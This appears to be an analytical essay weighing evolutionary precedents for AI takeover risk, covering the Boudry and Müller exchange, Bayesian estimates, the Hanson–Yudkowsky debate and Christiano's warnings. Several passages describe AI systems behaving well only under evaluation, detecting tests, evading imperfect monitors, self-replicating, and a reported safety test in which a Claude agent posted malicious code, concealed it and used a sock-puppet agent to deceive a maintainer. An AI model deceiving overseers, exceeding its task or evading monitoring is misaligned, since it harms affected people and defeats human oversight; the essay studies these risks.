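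The comparison with domestication has to pass Bartha's test as well. Breeders could make dogs docile because they could see which dogs were aggressive, and the dogs could not work out what the breeders wanted and hide their aggression. An AI system that understands how people evaluate it might behave well only during evaluation. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would do this, but object that one must first assume the system is selfish. They add that deception would be a Darwinian problem only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about natural selection, but it does not make the comparison with dogs more reliable, because selfishness or something like it might come from a flaw in training.

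They also expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows. Highly intelligent AI systems that escaped human control would probably plan their own development rather than leave it to chance. But people would still have lost control of them, so the argument is reassuring only about natural selection.

### The exchange of 2026

In their April 2026 article on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave several reasons why domestication might fail. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they object that the argument he made with Friederich assumes central control over copying. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, users, hobbyists and competitors help decide which versions spread. The company may select for docility, while a social media platform selects the same model for holding people's attention and a criminal selects it for getting past security filters.

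Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created traditional crops and breeds without a central plan. He thinks variety among the breeders makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish, just as dogs did not all become alike. He is probably right about AI in general, but one dangerous lineage could be enough to cause a disaster. If 2,000 groups modify AI systems independently, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous one that spreads, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent.

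The two sides also disagree about whether breeding AI for intelligence will weaken human control. Boudry points out that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess computers are a poor test because they can only choose chess moves. It would be more informative to see whether general-purpose AI systems that can use the internet and write software become harder to control as they improve.

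In July 2026 the journal PNAS published a short letter by Boudry and a reply by Müller and colleagues. According to the reply, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called Müller and colleagues' view of how close it is "overstated". They invoked the precautionary principle and said that AI companies' secrecy makes any estimate of the timing uncertain. They also said that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain the ability to reproduce.

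They also stood by their point that tests of behaviour alone can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. A billion uses would produce about 1,000 of them on average.

In *What Does AI Want?*, an essay responding to the reply, Boudry agrees that testing of this kind is risky but says that people domesticated every species this way until recently. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes. He and Friederich had already noted that the method sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders accidentally produced poisonous varieties. The comparison is less comforting when it comes to scale, because a breeder's mistake first affects one litter or field, while a company can release a faulty system to millions of people on the same day.

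Boudry also denies that current language models really deceive anyone. In biology, a deceiver benefits because deception helps its genes spread. A language model's future does not depend on whether it fools a user, so he thinks it only imitates the deceptive people in its training data. He grants that the imitation could be worrying. The distinction matters less than he suggests to someone trying to keep control of an AI system, because a false report about what the system has done is misleading whether or not the system benefits.

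Both sides distinguish breeding from blind selection, and both consider AI that reproduces outside human control dangerous. Researchers have already reported AI systems copying themselves. Boudry supports the proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents, though he wrote earlier that such a release would probably happen at some point anyway. He also accepts that attempts to wipe out feral AI would favour the versions that are hardest to wipe out.

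They disagree about what would happen next. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AI systems hunting down feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that arms races seldom end in permanent victory. But parasites need living hosts, so a parasite that killed them all would die out. AI systems that could run their own power stations and factories would not need people in this way. They would compete with people for resources, and Boudry himself notes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction.

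### What discoveries about cells could settle

If biologists proved that the mitochondrion arrived early, or that the nucleus began as a virus, Rainey and Hochberg would have to revise their description of the eukaryotic cell, and perhaps the lesson they draw from it. But neither Boudry nor Müller and his colleagues would have to change anything they said in the July exchange.

| Disagreement | Evidence that could help to settle it |
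|---|---|
| Whether the host was complex before it took in the bacterium | Better dates for gene duplications, or an archaeon with a nucleus |
| Whether the host gained control before or after the partners became dependent | The order in which the bacterium lost its genes and the host began to supply its proteins |
| Whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control | Tests of successive general-purpose AI systems |
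| Whether safety tests miss rare failures | Comparisons of test results with failures after release |
| Whether many independent developers end up favouring dangerous traits | Records of how people modify and copy published models |
| Whether AI systems can reproduce and evolve without people | Experiments in isolated computers, and monitoring of the internet |

Only the first two rows concern ancient cells. Answers to them could help show whether dependence usually comes before a loss of control, although younger mergers and living partnerships would be easier to study. The answers would not show whether AI companies select for obedience, or whether obedience in tests continues after release.

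Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter in PNAS that July, propose a way to investigate the questions about AI. They think the distinction between breeding and open evolution is useful, but that regulators cannot enforce it until they can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. They suggest assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help
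- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models
- whether rewards, popularity, profit or escape from detection favour some versions over others
- whether it can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions

Their example of why this is urgent is Continual Harness, a system in which an AI agent improves its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system clearly has variation and persistence, but on that description alone it is one agent changing over time. It would become an evolving population only if many copies differed and competed.

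Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigrees, that show where each version's instructions, memories and components came from. Developers could not release a system that could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would need a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and developers would have to test in advance that they could shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions.

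The letter's rules are mostly yes-or-no and don't specify how much of each property would be too much. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether an agent that can start ten temporary copies of itself under supervision counts as reproducing. The focus on lineages might also miss some kinds of evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce, because some persist while others disappear. If that applies to AI, long-lived systems that keep updating themselves could evolve without copying themselves, and regulators would have to track how they change as well as how they spread.

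## How far a precedent should move an estimate

Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent should probably raise that estimate by only a few percentage points after reading how a bacterium became the mitochondrion. The calculation behind this adjustment uses illustrative inputs because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the precedent would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if the whole argument from the cell to AI were sound. That would make it slightly stronger evidence than the missing car was for the neighbours' holiday. Suppose also that the reconstruction of the ancient event has a 0.6 chance of being right. If it is, the event has a 0.5 chance of belonging to a class with a real regularity, and if it does, that regularity has a 0.4 chance of applying to AI. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12. If any of them fails, the precedent is uninformative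 and has a ratio of 1. Averaging the two possibilities gives:

effective likelihood ratio = 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.36

The forecaster's odds rise from 1:9 to 1.36:9, a probability of about 13 per cent. Averaging the ratios is a shortcut, but it makes little difference here. A weighted average of the two final probabilities, 31 per cent if the argument is sound and 10 per cent if it isn't, gives 12.5 per cent.

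| Change to the inputs | Chance that every step is sound | Effective ratio | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1.36 | 13.1% |
| Reconstruction certain | 20% | 1.60 | 15.1% |
| Classification certain | 24% | 1.72 | 16.0% |
| Transfer certain | 30% | 1.90 | 17.4% |
| Transfer has only a 0.1 chance | 3% | 1.09 | 10.8% |
| Ratio of 10 instead of 4 | 12% | 2.08 | 18.8% |
| Every step certain | 100% | 4.00 | 30.8% |

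Transfer matters most of the three steps because it is the weakest and has the most room to improve. Even if biologists settled every dispute about the ancient cell, the estimate would rise by only two more percentage points. The prior matters more than any of the steps. The same effective ratio of 1.36 raises a prior of 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent and a prior of 50 per cent to 58 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the precedent counts against a takeover. If humans correspond to the host, the history of the cell suggests that they will stay in charge. Giving this reading a 12 per cent chance too, with a ratio of 1/4, lowers the estimate to about 12 per cent.

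### Whether multiplying the doubts exaggerates them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warns against estimates of this form. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75 per cent.

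Yudkowsky argues that three errors make estimates built from multiple stages too low. The first is failing to learn from the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the fifth should go up. The second is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, never took place. The third is avoiding probabilities close to 100 per cent, which lets a motivated sceptic make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

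Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had cited as an example Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a trap. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

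The errors could still affect the calculation for the precedent. A forecaster who learned that the reconstruction and classification were sound would know more about how control shifts between partners, and might give transfer a probability above 0.4. Raising both classification and transfer to 0.7 would lift the final estimate from 13 to 17 per cent. Someone could also skip classification and argue directly from one cell to AI.

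But the errors matter less here than in Silver's forecast. Trump had to pass every stage to win, so each extra stage pushed the forecast towards zero. The steps from the cell to AI are parts of an argument, and AI could take over even if the argument failed. Suppose a critic split the argument into 20 steps and gave each an 80 per cent chance. The precedent would then count for almost nothing, which might be too little, but the estimate would still be just above the original 10 per cent.

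### What each use of a precedent demands

A precedent can be useful without changing anyone's estimate. The table puts four uses in order, from the least demanding to the most.

| Use | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | An interesting resemblance | Clay ancestors may never have existed, but the idea helped Moravec to imagine machines displacing genes |
| Proving possibility | One well-established case of the same kind | The mitochondrion proves that a free-living organism can become part of another |
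| Illustrating a mechanism | A known cause, and reason to think it could operate in the new case | Genes moved from burst bacteria into the host, and skills might move from staff into software |
| Supplying a frequency | Many independent cases, including failures, that resemble the new one | None of the ancient events meets this standard |

A hypothesis suggested by a precedent still needs testing, but the test may not depend on the precedent. For example, the one-way flow of genes suggests that companies that hand a skill over to AI may never take it back. An economist could follow companies that had automated their accounts and count how many later rehired accountants. The results would be just as informative if biologists were wrong about that gene flow.

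The complex cell can reasonably be used, at most, to illustrate a mechanism, and even then the match is loose. Rainey mostly keeps to the modest uses and does not predict a transition, whereas Szathmáry's warning about evolvable AI is a forecast. The history of life can support that forecast only if someone shows how often new kinds of organisation replace or dominate old ones.

### Forecasting from past cases or from causes

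Forecasters have argued for two decades about whether a few great upheavals can support a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they can, but only weakly. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he treats history as a series of abrupt transitions between eras, each growing much faster than the last. Yudkowsky's essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives Hanson's figures.

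| Era | Approximate start | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Population | 860 years |
| Industry | 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson inferred that another transition might come within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. He had only three speed-ups to extrapolate from, and the quantity that doubles changes from brains to people to economic output, so the series is less uniform than it looks.

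Yudkowsky would put self-improving AI in a different class, with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he called the origin of life the "First World Takeover". Stars that burned longer did not pass that advantage on to other stars. Once a molecule began to copy itself, some copies contained errors, a few of those copied themselves better, and the improvements could build up. Someone who had seen only stars and rocks could not have predicted squirrels by extending earlier trends.

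Yudkowsky used the first self-copying molecule, a precedent even older and more dramatic than DNA, only to convey how large a change he expected, and said that he was not extrapolating from it. He calls arguments over which class AI belongs to "reference class tennis". People will be able to compare AI to the origin of life if one system suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful, to the start of farming if the whole economy speeds up, or to failed prophecies of the apocalypse if nothing much happens.

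He accepts that past cases are sometimes a good guide. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, which would have been the right prediction. Past essays are a good guide because there are many of them, they resemble the next essay about as much as they resemble one another, and the same habits probably affect each one. The origin of life, farming and AI have much less in common than a student's essays do.

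Where there are no similar past cases, Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it. Someone who understood how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles could make the same prediction without having seen anyone drink it. But the causal story may be wrong, and with no past cases to check it against, nobody may notice.

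Hanson similarly objected that Yudkowsky's categories, such as "optimization", were largely his own, whereas economists had tried theirs on many real cases. He also denied that past cases have to be nearly identical to the one being forecast. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he answered the claim that nothing was similar enough to AI by proposing another comparison class, made up of events that someone had predicted would be unlike anything before.

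Hanson put the chance that the historical pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, and in *Foom Debate, Again* he said that it suggested a "useful if weak data-driven prior". "Foom" is his and Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, runaway rise in one AI system's power. Hanson gave this less than a 1 per cent chance in 2008, while he put Yudkowsky's estimate at over 10 per cent.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later scored the smaller predictions Yudkowsky and Hanson had made during their debate and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Those predictions were about developments that might come before superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), so they are only indirect evidence about what will happen once it exists.

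The list of major transitions does badly by both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's standards. Hanson wants categories that experts have tested on related problems, but biologists have spent decades using the transitions to explain new kinds of organisation, not to predict who will control whom. Yudkowsky would consider the cases too few and too unlike AI. Both would still accept the list as a source of causes worth looking for.

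### What a precedent adds to direct evidence

In November 2026 Christiano based a much more urgent warning on evidence about AI itself. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that he thought the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

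Christiano is concerned about what training rewards. Developers want a model to help people, but they train it to get high scores, and models are learning to get those scores in other ways. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes his example, which comes from a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then tried to hide what it had done, and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

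Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses why training might produce such behaviour. The model earns a reward when it completes its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. On average it therefore earns:

expected score = reward × chance of success − penalty × chance of being caught

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns 10 points and getting caught loses 15. A model that obeys the rules succeeds half the time and averages 5 points. One that breaks them succeeds 90 per cent of the time and gets caught 20 per cent of the time, averaging 6 points (9 − 3). Training would favour breaking the rules. A monitor that caught 30 per cent of violations would reverse this by cutting the rule-breaker's average to 4.5. But if further training taught the model to evade the monitor, and only 10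 per cent of violations were caught, the average would rise to 7.5. Baum warns that more training can therefore make a model less safe.

The analysis shows what training would favour under these conditions, but researchers have to test whether a particular model has learned to break rules. Some evidence is encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning they mostly do what people want, but remained very worried about future ones.

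Tests can also mislead. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. If a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of safety. Direct evidence can therefore be as weak as an ancient precedent, but researchers can improve it, for example by designing tests that models do not recognise.

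Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Biologists can at least look for such examples among living species, though how rare they are depends on whether manipulation by parasites such as the rabies virus counts as control.

Direct evidence can make a precedent partly redundant. If both parents are short-sighted, their child is more likely to be short-sighted too, but once the child has taken an eye test, the parents' eyesight adds almost nothing to the estimate. Similarly, the history of the cell might suggest that people who depend on AI will find it hard to stop using it. If a government had tried switching off the AI systems in its hospitals and tax offices for a week, the results would be a much better guide to how hard stopping is.

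Suppose, again for illustration, that direct evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio of 5. It would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 36 per cent. If the precedent were independent of that evidence, its ratio of 1.36 would then raise the estimate to 43 per cent. If the precedent and the evidence overlapped so much that the precedent's ratio fell to 1.1, the estimate would reach only 38 per cent.

A precedent could add most to an estimate where direct evidence is missing. Nobody has observed what happens after several generations of people have depended on AI, whereas some partnerships between cells have lasted more than a billion years. However, foresight, politics and the speed of technology make the comparison with cells least reliable for these long-term effects.

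### High stakes and weak evidence

Müller and colleagues argue in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that governments should not wait for better evidence. They quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under that principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat.

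Even a small probability of takeover can justify a safety measure. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a takeover, which would cause a loss equivalent to 1,000 units. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of a takeover is above 0.2 per cent, because half that probability multiplied by 1,000 is then more than 1. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore support the measure, as should someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

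On these numbers, though, the precedent hardly ever affects the decision. With an effective ratio of 1.36, it would raise an estimate past the threshold for acting only if that estimate had been between about 0.15 and 0.2 per cent. The precedent matters more for measures that require large sacrifices, such as a long halt to AI development, because these are justified only if the risk is fairly high. People also most need to know how strong the evidence is when they are deciding on such measures.

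Müller and colleagues go further than the Rio Declaration. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they say the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under that rule, an outcome's probability doesn't matter as long as some expert takes it seriously. The rule also gives no clear answer when each option has its own worst case. Christiano wants AI companies to slow down, but Gibbs reports that he also fears the United States deciding that AI is too dangerous to continue after a rival country has obtained the technology. Stopping and continuing could then both end badly, and choosing between them would require some idea of how likely each disaster was. The Rio Declaration avoids part of this problem by asking for cost-effective measures.

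They also reply that it should be alarming that Hendrycks, who has worked on AI development, and their own team, which includes Szathmáry, a founder of the theory of major transitions, converge on the "intuition" that regulators should act immediately. But the two opinions are not independent, since the team had read Hendrycks and cites his argument. Szathmáry's expertise is also most relevant to reconstructing and classifying ancient events. In the illustrative calculation, complete certainty about the reconstruction and classification would raise the estimate from 13 to about 20 per cent, and the doubt about transfer to AI would remain.

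The most useful comparison in Müller and colleagues' reply is with a much more recent event, the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the pandemic, they write, scientists already knew all the conceivable routes by which new diseases could pass from animals to people, and stricter regulation could have limited them. This is evidence that governments can leave a known danger in place until after a disaster, not that AI will evolve out of control. Historians can check the claim about governments against documents and witnesses.
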